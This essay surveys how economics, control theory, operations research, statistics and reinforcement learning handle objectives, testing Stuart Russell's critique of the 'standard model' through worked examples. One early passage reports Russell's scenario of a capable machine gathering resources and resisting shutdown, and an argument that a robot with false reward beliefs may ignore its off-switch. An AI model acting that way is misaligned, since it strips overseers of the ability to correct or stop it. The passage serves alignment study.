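# Fixed objectives in economics, control theory, operations research and statistics

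## Russell's claim and four ways to test it

An objective is the quantity that a decision-making method maximizes or minimizes. Economists usually call it utility or welfare, control engineers call it cost, statisticians call it loss, and researchers who build programs that learn by trial and error call it reward. It assigns a number to each possible result, so "best" has a definite meaning and a person or computer can search for the best option.

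The objective of a simple navigation app, for example, is expected travel time, so the app recommends the route that takes the fewest minutes on average. Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a highway, which takes 35 minutes on nineteen days out of twenty and two hours on the twentieth, or by a back road that always takes 45 minutes. The app recommends the highway, which averages just over 39 minutes. A driver who has an hour to catch a flight might well prefer the back road, because the highway carries a one-in-twenty chance of missing the plane. The app calculated the averages correctly, but someone at the company chose average travel time as the thing to minimize, and this driver wanted something slightly different.

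Calculations of this kind appear throughout economics, statistics, control theory (the design of systems that regulate machines) and operations research (the mathematics of logistics, manufacturing and similar problems). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that these fields and artificial intelligence all share one way of working, and that it is the wrong foundation for very capable machines.

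### The standard model

In *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book for general readers, Russell describes what each field optimizes. Control theorists, whose systems run machines from jumbo jets to insulin pumps, minimize a cost function that typically measures deviation from desired behavior. In operations research, a solution maximizes an expected sum of rewards over time. Statisticians want learning algorithms that minimize an expected loss, which penalizes prediction errors. Economists look for mechanisms and policies that maximize the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. Russell calls the scheme these fields share the *standard model*, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it.

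His wording varies from text to text. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes of a "fixed, known objective" and repeats the list of fields without corporate profit. He is harsher in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that predates the book, where he writes that economics, statistics, control theory and operations research have little to offer on how to identify the purposes people really desire, and that they assume objectives are "simply implanted into the machine."

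That is a separate accusation, because economists or engineers could optimize a fixed objective in every textbook exercise and still have argued for decades about how to choose one. Anyone can check the 2019 wording by opening a control textbook and finding the cost function. Checking the earlier wording requires evidence of what practitioners worried about before they started optimizing.

### From Aristotle's doctor to utility

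Russell traces the scheme back to Aristotle, who described reasoning as finding the means to a given end. A doctor, Aristotle observed, does not deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. His account did not allow for chance. In 1662 the French theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld proposed that people maximize the expected value of the outcome, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. By that rule, a 5 percent chance of $100, worth $5 on average, is better than a 20 percent chance of $10, worth $2.

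The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli saw in the eighteenth century that choosing by expected monetary value works badly for large sums. Russell illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10,000,000 and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble's expected value is one dollar higher, but hardly anyone would take it. Bernoulli proposed averaging *utility* instead, an inner measure of benefit that grows more slowly than money. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would persuade them to give up a sure ten million, they answered about 50 percent, which implies that a billion had only about twice the utility of ten million for them.

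In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based utility on axioms about preferences. Under one axiom, transitivity, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Under another, a person choosing between two lotteries with the same two prizes prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper that Russell co-wrote, traces the idea to much the same sources and adds John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, so he held this view of the idea's history long before he began to warn about it.

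The last step in the story changes what an objective is. Aristotle's doctor has an end and knows it. But an observer can write down a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function after seeing how the person chooses, even if the person has never heard of it. Russell accepts this and calls expected-utility maximization a "purely external description." For example, a cyclist without brakes who would rather hit a wall at ten miles an hour than at twenty chooses rationally without calculating anything.

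An *attributed objective* is one that an observer ascribes to someone to describe their choices. An *assigned objective* is one that a designer gives to a procedure or machine to optimize. If an observer attributes the wrong objective, the description is wrong. In an example from Russell, a machine that watched a chess player blunder and assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player preferred to lose. Assigning the wrong objective leads to bad actions, because the machine carries it out.

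Economists work with both kinds of objective. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they use perfect rationality as an abstract model for forecasting and for designing market mechanisms. To forecast, they need only attribute objectives to buyers and sellers, but to design a market they must also decide what it is for. Even for a machine, the assigned objective can differ from the attributed one. DeepMind's engineers assigned AlphaGo the objective of winning at Go, but that doesn't settle whether the finished program has a purpose of its own. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, praises him for explaining that the understanding of agency is too crude for coherent talk about such a purpose.

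Russell argues that the standard model goes wrong by applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. It is reasonable to call people intelligent when their actions achieve their objectives, because those objectives are their own. Machines have no objectives of their own, so under the same definition someone has to specify one for them.

### The objection and the alternative

Russell argues that outside puzzles and board games, people can seldom write an objective down completely and correctly. He takes the warning from the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 had just seen a checkers program learn to outplay its creator. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. For example, a program that recommends medical treatments ought to reflect the preferences of patients, families,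 doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers, and nobody knows these at the outset of a given case. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper that takes the term "standard model" from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, raises the similar but smaller question of whether fuel efficiency is part of an autonomous vehicle's objective.

Leaving something out of the objective may do little harm while the machine is weak. In Russell's account, a more capable machine would pursue the objective as written and take steps in advance to secure it, which could include gathering resources and resisting attempts to switch it off. He sees an early example in social media, where algorithms that maximize clicks do better if they make users more predictable, and more extreme users are more predictable. This mechanism is plausible, but Russell also blames it for the resurgence of fascism, a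 much bigger claim than the example supports.

The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, was not persuaded that any of this justifies a change of method across AI and its neighboring disciplines. His examples of simple fixed objectives are a GPS that minimizes travel time and a trading program that maximizes profit. He writes that engineers have nearly always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he sees no reason why they cannot do so again. Hanson quotes Russell conceding part of the point, that the standard model worked well while machines were stupid and had a limited scope of action. They therefore disagree mostly about future machines. For the work of economists, engineers and statisticians over the past century, the more modest question is whether the objective was good enough for the job and whether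 anyone checked that it was.

Russell's alternative is a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are. He and his colleagues formalize it as an *assistance game* between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which does not know it but receives the same reward as the human. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as the human acts, asks or forbids. This extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior. Rohin Shah, in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible*, explains the simplest result, the off-switch game. The robot can take an action worth *u* to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)] on average, which is never less than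 E[*u*], the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. For example, if the robot thinks *u* is equally likely to be 10 or −20, acting is worth −5 on average, switching off 0, and waiting 5. If the human sometimes decides wrongly, however, a robot that is fairly sure of *u* may do better not to wait, and Shah reports an argument by Ryan Carey that a robot with false beliefs about the reward may not obey the switch at all. The larger difficulty, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), is that the approach depends on the machine's ability to understand what people truly prefer, which people themselves find hard to work out.

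### Whether anyone believes in it

Readers of the book have disagreed about how standard the standard model is. In an online discussion, one reviewer saw no expert consensus in its favor. The reviewer thought that people seemed to find it a simple way to think about goals in the abstract, that few were defending it against Russell, and that it was unclear whether Russell thought they were. A commenter agreed that AI researchers do not urge one another to write down an objective that captures their goal with certainty, but replied that nearly all their algorithms presuppose some specification of the goal. According to the commenter, this is as true of older branches such as search, constraint satisfaction and logic as it is of deep learning, and it is how people do AI research even though nobody decided on it. The only exception the commenter knew of was human-robot interaction, where researchers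 had grappled with objectives that are hard to write down.

The reply seems right about AI, but it makes the other fields harder to judge. If the standard model is a habit that comes with the methods, then using a cost function is weak evidence of what anyone believed. An engineer may enter a cost function because the software will not run without one. To learn whether she thought it described what she wanted, one has to look at how she chose it and how she responded to the result.

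### Four tests

The phrase "fixed objective supplied by humans" bundles several properties together, and an objective can have some of them without the others.

An objective is *scalar* if it ranks every outcome by a single number. The navigation app's objective is scalar because it ranks routes only by travel time, so 39 minutes beats 45. A scalar objective can combine many considerations if someone has set the exchange rates between them, such as how many minutes a dollar of toll is worth. People who keep two measures and decline to set a rate between them do not have a scalar objective. Russell supposes that an adult who could watch detailed films of two possible future lives would be able to prefer one or call them equal. Perhaps so, but being able to make that comparison is far from already having a number for each life.

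An objective is *exogenous* if it comes from outside the analysis, which neither derives nor revises it. Aristotle's doctor does not get the goal of healing from medicine. Similarly, average travel time is exogenous to the route-finding algorithm, which would work equally well with distance or fuel. But suppose the company's engineers dislike the recommended routes and add a penalty for unreliable roads. The objective now comes partly from the team's analysis but is still exogenous to the algorithm, so whether it counts as exogenous depends on whose analysis is meant.

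An objective is *fixed and known* if someone has specified it fully beforehand and it does not change while the decision maker acts or learns. The decision maker may still be uncertain about the world. An app that cannot foresee a traffic jam faces *model uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about how the world responds to actions. An app that cannot tell whether this driver cares about average minutes or about arriving by two o'clock faces *objective uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which objective is the right one. Russell complains that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that model uncertainty was inevitable but went on assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. He grants that objective uncertainty can be averaged away when no further evidence about the objective can arrive. As Russell describes his own proposal, the robot always has the fixed objective of maximizing the human's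 reward but does not know what that reward is.

Finally, an objective is *faithful* if its users believe it expresses what they actually want. Because this depends on their beliefs, you can't tell from the formula alone. One forecaster may minimize squared error because an error twice as large does four times the damage in her business, and another because squares make the algebra easy. The second is using a *surrogate*, an objective that someone optimizes in place of another because it is easier to compute or measure. A faithful objective can still be the wrong one. King Midas sincerely wanted everything he touched to turn to gold, and Wiener was warning people in Midas's position. Someone who knows she is using a surrogate at least has a reason to compare the result with what she wanted, though she may forget to.

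Russell says outright that objectives are exogenous, fixed and known, and the quantities he lists imply that they are scalar. It is harder to tell whether he thinks economists and engineers regard their objectives as faithful, because he mostly describes what would happen to people who did.

These tests apply to cases from every field on Russell's list, plus machine learning. The economics cases are the consumer's utility function and the objectives of social planners, central banks and employers who pay for performance. Control theory has the quadratic cost and robust control, and operations research has the measure of effectiveness and methods for handling several goals at once. The statistics case is Abraham Wald's loss function, and the machine learning cases are surrogate losses and the reward in reinforcement learning. Economists attribute a utility function to the shopper, while programmers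 assign a reward to the learning program, and several of the other cases involve both attributing and assigning an objective.

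## How utilities, costs, rewards and losses translate into one another

A shopkeeper orders newspapers each evening without knowing how many customers will want one the next day. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Each customer who leaves without a paper costs her $3, and each unsold paper costs her $1. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem and would minimize her expected cost. An economist would maximize expected utility, a statistician would minimize expected loss, and a reinforcement learning researcher would maximize expected reward. If they all measure these quantities in dollars, all four would tell her to order 75 papers. This agreement supports Russell's claim that the fields share a way of working.

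### One order in four vocabularies

An operations researcher would minimize the expected cost. If the shopkeeper orders *q* papers and demand turns out to be *D*, the expected cost is

C(*q*) = E[3 × max(*D* − *q*, 0) + 1 × max(*q* − *D*, 0)],

where E stands for the average over all possible demands. To find the best *q*, consider one extra paper. It stays unsold with probability *q*/100, which costs $1, and otherwise it saves $3. The extra paper is therefore worth ordering as long as 3 × (1 − *q*/100) is greater than *q*/100, which is true up to 75. Ordering 75 costs her $37.50 a day on average. If she orders 50, the average demand, she loses $50, a third more. Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor*, give the general rule. With a shortage cost *b* and a holding cost *h*, the best order is the *b*/(*b* + *h*) quantile of demand, the number that demand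 stays below with that probability. Here that is the 75 percent quantile.

An economist might start from profit instead. Suppose the shopkeeper buys papers for $1 and sells them for $4. A missed sale then loses her a $3 margin and an unsold paper wastes $1, so the costs are the same as before. In the profit version of the problem, which appears in *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021), the best order is the quantile at (price − cost)/price, again 75 percent. Each day's profit equals 3*D* minus the cost of missed sales and unsold papers, because a shopkeeper who guessed demand perfectly would earn $3 per customer. Her order doesn't affect *D*, so the 3*D* term adds $150 to her average profit whatever she orders.

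A reinforcement learning researcher would put a minus sign on the cost and call the result a reward. A statistician would treat the order as a prediction of demand, with a loss of 3 for each unit the prediction is too low and 1 for each unit it is too high. Abraham Wald called the expected loss the risk, and the prediction that minimizes it is the 75 percent quantile of demand. Statisticians who estimate quantiles usually scale the two weights to add up to 1, which here makes them 0.75 and 0.25. As Yuan and Wang point out, the stocking cost is *b* + *h*, or 4, times this scaled loss.

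| Objective | Order 50 | Order 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost (minimize) | 50 | 37.5 |
| Expected profit (maximize) | 100 | 112.5 |
| Expected reward (maximize) | −50 | −37.5 |
| Expected quantile loss (minimize) | 12.5 | 9.375 |

The translation works only if everyone uses the same costs. A statistician who minimized squared error out of habit would predict the mean, 50, and a shopkeeper who ordered that many would lose $12.50 a day.

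Economists would also ask how the shopkeeper feels about risk. Suppose her utility from a day's profit is −exp(−profit/100), a standard curve for someone who dislikes risk. She would then only just accept a coin flip in which she wins $100 or loses $49. Her best order is about 49, compared with 75 if her utility rises in proportion to money.

### What kind of number a utility is

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from a person's preferences among lotteries with given probabilities. The shopkeeper who knows that demand is uniform chooses among such lotteries, because each order gives every possible profit a known probability.

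In a theorem published in 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given. In his theorem, preferences are among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Suppose the shopkeeper would rather win a prize if demand exceeds 60 than win the same prize if demand is below 60. Savage took this to mean that she considers demand above 60 more likely. He proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility function.

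Savage needed strong assumptions to do this. One is that for every outcome, some act produces it in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected to this assumption. For example, no act can bring bliss to everyone in a world where a meteor has wiped out humanity. The entry also warns that other combinations of beliefs and decision rules can describe the same preferences.

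Both theorems derive an objective from preferences. A programmer who assigns a reward starts with an objective and uses it to produce behavior, and has no theorem to show that the reward matches anyone's preferences.

Utilities also carry less information than costs. *Utility Theory* (1988) says that economists use ordinal utility to study consumers and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to study risky choices. An ordinal utility function only ranks outcomes, so any increasing transformation of it, such as cubing every number, works equally well. The encyclopedia gives an example of why a ranking is not enough under risk. A walker thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to carrying the umbrella and 0 to getting wet. On average, carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her and leaving it at home is worth 4, so she takes it. If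 the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes have the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so she leaves it.

Only a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant, therefore leaves a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function representing the same preferences over gambles. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a transformation of this kind. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, whereas the shopkeeper's $12.50 saving is a definite amount that she can compare with her rent. The utilities also do not measure how much someone enjoys things when no risk is involved. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, notes that Savage warned against interpreting them that way and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty, a utility whose differences are supposed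 to mean something even without risk, "a meaningless concept."

### Decisions in sequence

Many decisions affect the ones that come after them. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman looked for a way to plan such sequences without comparing them all. Ten decisions with ten options each already give ten billion possible plans. Bellman noticed that whatever the first decision is, the remaining ones must be the best possible from the situation it leads to. One can therefore choose each action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the situation that follows. The *Bellman equation* is

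V(*s*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[V(*s′*)] },

where *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s′* the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example in which a maintenance manager decides each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine. A low-mileage engine earns 1 per period and has a 50 percent chance of becoming a high-mileage engine, which earns only 0.2 and stays high-mileage if kept. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and provides a low-mileage one for the next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, having a low-mileage engine is worth 5.34 and having a high-mileage one is worth 4.31. The manager should keep the first and replace the second. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns more today, but its long-run value is only 0.2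 + 0.9 × 4.31, or 4.08, compared with 4.31 for replacing it.

A control engineer would solve the same problem by minimizing costs and call the result the cost-to-go instead of the value function. A glossary in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) pairs action with control, agent with controller, and the reward of a stage with the negative of its cost. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) has a similar table. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that turning costs into rewards by reversing their sign never changes the best policy as long as the total is a linear function of the costs at each step. Reversing the sign of every step then reverses the sign of the total, so the plan with the lowest cost also has the highest reward. Plain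 sums, discounted sums, long-run averages and expected values all qualify.

Discounting is riskier than the sign change because it can change which plan is best. Georgiev and colleagues describe a robot on a line that starts at position 0 and should reach position 5, where it can stop. A step from position *x* costs *x* + 1, so walking to the goal costs 15. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total cost of pushing is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing forever costs 10 and walking to the goal costs about 11.4, so the best plan is never to leave. Economists use the discount factor to describe how impatient people are. According to Rawat, reinforcement learning researchers often choose it to keep infinite sums finite, but it is still part of the objective.

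Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, counts over 15 research communities that study sequential decisions, including stochastic programming and optimal stopping, each with its own vocabulary. To unify them, he describes all their problems with five elements: the state, the decisions, the new information that arrives, the rule for how the state changes, and the objective. For a battery connected to a wind farm and the electricity grid, the state includes the energy stored and the current price, the decisions are flows of energy, and the new information is any change in wind, demand or price. The aim is to find the policy (a rule that turns each state into a decision) with the highest expected total contribution.

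Powell complains that reinforcement learning researchers specify a reward for each step and leave the rest of the objective implicit. If the shopkeeper experiments with different orders in her shop for a month, her losses during that month matter, but if she experiments in a simulator, only the rule she ends up with matters. The reward for a single day is the same in both cases, but she should experiment more boldly in the simulator. Powell's framework can express either objective, and he calls it "insensitive to the choice of objective function." This makes the framework general, but it also means that the framework doesn't help anyone choose an objective.

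### When the shortage cost is uncertain

Suppose now that the shopkeeper doesn't know how much she minds turning a customer away. The right figure is equally likely to be $1 or $5. If she can learn nothing more before she orders, she can use the average, $3, because the expected cost of any order rises linearly with the shortage cost. Her uncertainty about the objective therefore changes neither her order of 75 nor her expected loss of $37.50.

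If she can find out the shortage cost first, perhaps by talking to her regular customers, she orders 50 when it is $1, at an expected cost of $25, and 83.3 when it is $5, at an expected cost of $41.67. The average is $33.33, so finding out is worth up to $4.17 a day. A program that treated the shortage cost as known to be $3 would assign no value to this information.

Russell grants that uncertainty about the objective can be averaged away, but not once more evidence might arrive. He concludes that the main difference between his proposal and the standard model is that the machine receives information about preferences while it is running.

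The existing mathematics can accommodate this flow. The state in Powell's framework includes beliefs about unknown quantities, so it could include a belief about the shortage cost as well as one about demand. Whether to ask the customers first would be another decision in the sequence. The shopkeeper would calculate the value of learning about her own objective in the same way as the value of learning about demand. Russell's criticism therefore applies more to what AI researchers usually include in their models than to what the models can represent.

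Averaging has its own difficulty, though, which is easy to miss when both candidates are in dollars. Suppose they are instead utility functions inferred from choices, so their units are arbitrary. Dividing the second candidate by five changes its shortage and leftover costs from 5 and 1 to 1 and 0.2. By itself it still leads to an order of 83.3, but the average of the two candidates now has a shortage cost of 1 and a leftover cost of 0.6, which lowers the best order under that average from 75 to 62.5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no reason to prefer either scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for comparisons between people, where nobody can assume that 10 units of Alice's utility equal 10 of Bob's. Anyone averaging over possible objectives must first choose an exchange rate between them, and that choice is a judgment about what matters.

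### Worst cases and constraints

Some objectives depend on the worst case rather than an average. Suppose the shopkeeper wants to minimize her largest possible cost. If she orders *q*, her cost is highest either when 100 customers come, which costs her 3 × (100 − *q*), or when nobody comes, which costs her *q*. The larger of these two costs is smallest when they are equal, so she orders 75. This is the same order as before only because demand is uniform. If demand were nearly always about 20 and reached 100 once a year, the worst-case order would still be 75, while the order with the lowest expected cost would be close to 20.

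If she looks at her worst possible profit instead of her worst possible cost, the answer changes. The worst that can happen is that nobody comes and she loses the $1 she paid for each paper, so she should order none. Cost and profit gave the same order when she was averaging because the difference between them, 3*D*, had a fixed average, but it does not drop out in a worst case. An engineer who designs a controller for the worst case therefore has to choose carefully which quantity to measure it by.

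Powell allows objectives that depend on the worst performance in any period, but he notes that one cannot then simply add up the contributions. He replaces the sum with an operator that takes in the whole sequence, and concedes that this makes the framework less clear. Research on slot machines with unknown payoffs is similarly divided. Statisticians in one tradition start with probabilities for the payoffs and maximize the expected winnings, while computer scientists often seek a guaranteed limit on how far a player can fall behind someone who always used the best machine. Rawat writes that the answers are not directly comparable.

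A constraint can be replaced by a charge, but the right charge depends on the circumstances. Suppose the shopkeeper's shelf holds only 60 papers. If she ignored the shelf but charged herself an extra $0.60 for every paper she ordered, her best order would fall to exactly 60. Powell puts constraints into the objective in this way, with multipliers that act as prices. But if demand rose so that it was uniform between 0 and 200, the same $0.60 charge would lead her to order 120 papers for a shelf that still holds 60.

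Control engineers often care most about a property that a system either has or lacks. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes stability as a central aim of control. A stable system that starts near its target stays near it. Engineers can prove stability without minimizing anything, by finding a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that never increases as the system moves. The paper also compares how reinforcement learning and control theory approach a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. Reinforcement learning researchers try to make it run as fast as possible, while control theorists have more often tried to make a robot's joints follow a given path. For some linear systems with quadratic costs, minimizing the cost also gives a proof of stability, because the optimal cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function. But Russell's description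 of control theory as the minimization of a cost function leaves out much of what control theorists do.

### One equation, two research cultures

Researchers who share an equation may use it to answer different questions. Rawat calls economics an "inference culture," whose main task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning a "control culture," whose main task is to act in it. Economists put much of their effort into estimating people's preferences from data, and the best policy then follows almost as a by-product. Engineers typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute a good policy in time. Rawat therefore considers the match between reward and utility inexact, since a researcher who trains a program knows the reward, while an economist usually has to estimate the utility.

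The bus engine example is a simplified version of a problem that the economist John Rust studied in 1987. Rust used a maintenance manager's record of engine replacements to estimate what a replacement cost the manager, whereas an engineer would start with that cost and calculate when to replace the engine.

Both cultures also model choices that look random with the same formula, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/τ). A larger τ spreads the choices more evenly. With τ at 0.1 and the values above, the probability that a manager replaces a high-mileage engine is about 91 percent. In reinforcement learning, the other 9 percent are cases where a program experiments because it does not yet know how well each action works. In economics, they are cases where the manager, who always does what is best for him, keeps the engine for a reason the economist cannot see, such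 as that it sounds healthier than its mileage suggests.

This complicates Russell's harsher accusation, that the neighboring fields have little to offer on how to identify what people really want. Economists have long worked on that question, but usually for attributed objectives. An economist who infers the manager's costs from his records learns how he weighs repairs against replacements, but the bus company may want him to weigh them differently.

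## Economics: the consumer's utility function

Consumer theory, the branch of economics that explains what people buy, attributes a utility function to every shopper. Economists infer this function from prices and purchases by asking whether someone who maximized it would have bought the same things.

Russell's standard model, in which people supply the objective, therefore fits the consumer poorly. The rest of his description fits better, because economists have usually assumed that the consumer has a utility function, knows it and keeps the same one from one purchase to the next. They have also tested and disputed these assumptions, and a few have built models without them.

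### When purchases fit a utility function

Early economists thought of utility as a quantity of satisfaction inside the consumer. In a 1938 paper, which the economist Alan Isaac quotes in his lecture notes, Paul Samuelson hoped to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept." He started from purchases, which an observer can see. If a person buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Samuelson's axiom was that she will not then buy the other basket when she could afford the first.

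Samuelson's attempt to remove utility from consumer theory ended up showing when economists may use it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's axiom from pairs of baskets to longer chains of them. According to *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006), most economists think he completed Samuelson's program by proving that revealed preference is logically equivalent to ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes. Samuelson had already softened his position by 1947, allowing that the two approaches could complement each other.

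An economist sees only a list of a shopper's purchases, not all the choices the shopper might make. Sydney Afriat worked with such lists in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964) and published his theorem about them in 1967. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem in terms of cycles, which are chains of baskets that lead back to where they started, each bought when the next was affordable. A preference in a cycle is strict when the rejected basket was cheaper than the one the shopper bought. Some continuous and increasing utility function fits the purchases if and only if no cycle contains a strict preference, a condition called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

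A shopper's purchases on just two days can rule out every increasing utility function. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys one apple and two pears for $5, although two apples and one pear would have cost $4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear for $5, although one apple and two pears would have cost $4. On Monday she could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the remaining dollar on another apple, so if more fruit is always better, she must strictly prefer the basket she bought. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite preference between the two baskets.

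Now suppose she buys two apples and one pear on Monday and one apple and two pears on Tuesday. Each day, the basket she buys costs $4 and the other would have cost $5. If she couldn't afford the $5 basket on either day, her choices are consistent, and Afriat's method produces a utility function that fits them. With *x* apples and *y* pears, one such function is the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*. At Monday's prices, a basket costs *x* + 2*y* dollars, so no basket she could buy for $4 scores above 4, and hers scores exactly 4. The same reasoning applies to Tuesday, when a basket costs 2*x* + *y* dollars.

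The product *xy* also fits the purchases on both days, but it ranks some other baskets differently from Afriat's function. For example, it ranks one apple and one pear above four apples, while Afriat's function ranks them below. Two purchases are not enough to show which function is right. More purchases would narrow the range of functions that fit, but an economist who finds one cannot assume it is the only one.

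Passing the test can also be easy. The shopper will pass even if she picks her baskets at random, as long as she always spends all her income and it rises so fast that each week she can afford everything she could have bought the week before. She never rejects a later basket in favor of an earlier one, because she could not afford the later basket when she bought the earlier one.

A shopper can also fail the test for an innocent reason. The first shopper may have changed her mind overnight, or had a guest on Tuesday who liked apples. If economists let tastes change between every two purchases, any list of purchases would fit, so the theorem tests whether a utility function exists only together with the assumption that tastes stayed the same.

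### Stable tastes as a rule of method

Stigler and Becker (1977) defended a much stronger version of the assumption that tastes are fixed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

Stigler and Becker treated tastes as fixed largely for methodological reasons. Economists who attribute a change in behavior to a change in taste must leave the rest of the explanation to psychologists. If they rule that out, they have to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by whether it led to more useful results.

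To explain behavior with fixed tastes, Stigler and Becker assumed that people want market goods only for what they can produce with them, using time and skill, such as the enjoyment of music. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they want. He attributed this to a change in the listener, whereas Stigler and Becker attributed it to a fall in the price of enjoyment. Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth $20, and an hour of Mozart gives her one unit of enjoyment as a novice and two after some years of practice. The price of a unit has fallen from $20 to $10, so she consumes more of it, though her tastes have not changed.

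Heroin works the other way in their account. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user who will not give up much euphoria takes more and more heroin even as the euphoria falls. They concluded that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would reduce addicts' use of it only a little, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good would reduce its use a good deal.

Predictions like these can turn out false, so the approach does more than rename tastes. But nobody can observe a stock of "euphoric capital" either, and an economist who may invent such stocks is nearly as free as one who may invent tastes. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used the framework in a field experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities. They measured attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence, and found that these differed considerably between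 people at a given time. This seems to count against similar tastes, but Stigler and Becker could reply that the participants had different histories and so had built up different skills.

At one point they write that heroin users who accurately foresee the consequences have higher utility than they would if someone prevented them from using it. They are now using a function that was attributed to people to explain their purchases as a measure of how well off those people are. For that purpose the function has to be faithful, meaning that it expresses what the users actually want, and a good fit to their purchases does not show that it does.

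### Preferences that institutions shape

The economist Samuel Bowles argued the opposite in 1998, saying that markets and other economic institutions shape what people want as well as what they can get. If so, tastes are not exogenous, and it becomes hard to judge an institution by how well it satisfies them. Suppose neighbors used to mind one another's children and now pay for daycare. Parents may prefer whichever arrangement they grew up with, in which case the result of a survey would depend on which group was asked.

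In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) proves that it is still possible to speak of improvement when people's preferences change with their situation, provided those preferences are adaptive. This roughly means that people who move to something they prefer go on preferring it once they are used to it. For example, a man in the city who would rather live in a village must still prefer the village after settling there. If preferences are adaptive and some technical assumptions hold, a series of changes, each an improvement by the person's preferences at the time, never leads back to its starting point. One unchanging function can then rank all the situations. No such function exists for someone who longs for the village when in the city and for the city when in the village, because he could go back and forth forever.

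This result restores something like a fixed objective, but it relies on an assumption about psychology that may be false. The idea of finding something constant beneath changeable behavior is much older. Day (1986), in *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing*, associates it with Descartes and Kant, who held that the way experience influences people depends on innate structure. Stigler and Becker's listener fits this pattern because practice changes her skill at listening while her utility function stays the same.

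### Preference reversals

All of these economists assume that a person at a given moment has preferences that an observer can discover. Lichtenstein and Slovic, two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, found evidence against even this assumption. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they showed students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

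The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. In two of the three experiments they gave the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play the bet, and in the other they gave the highest price they would pay for it. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should ask a higher selling price for the bet she chose.

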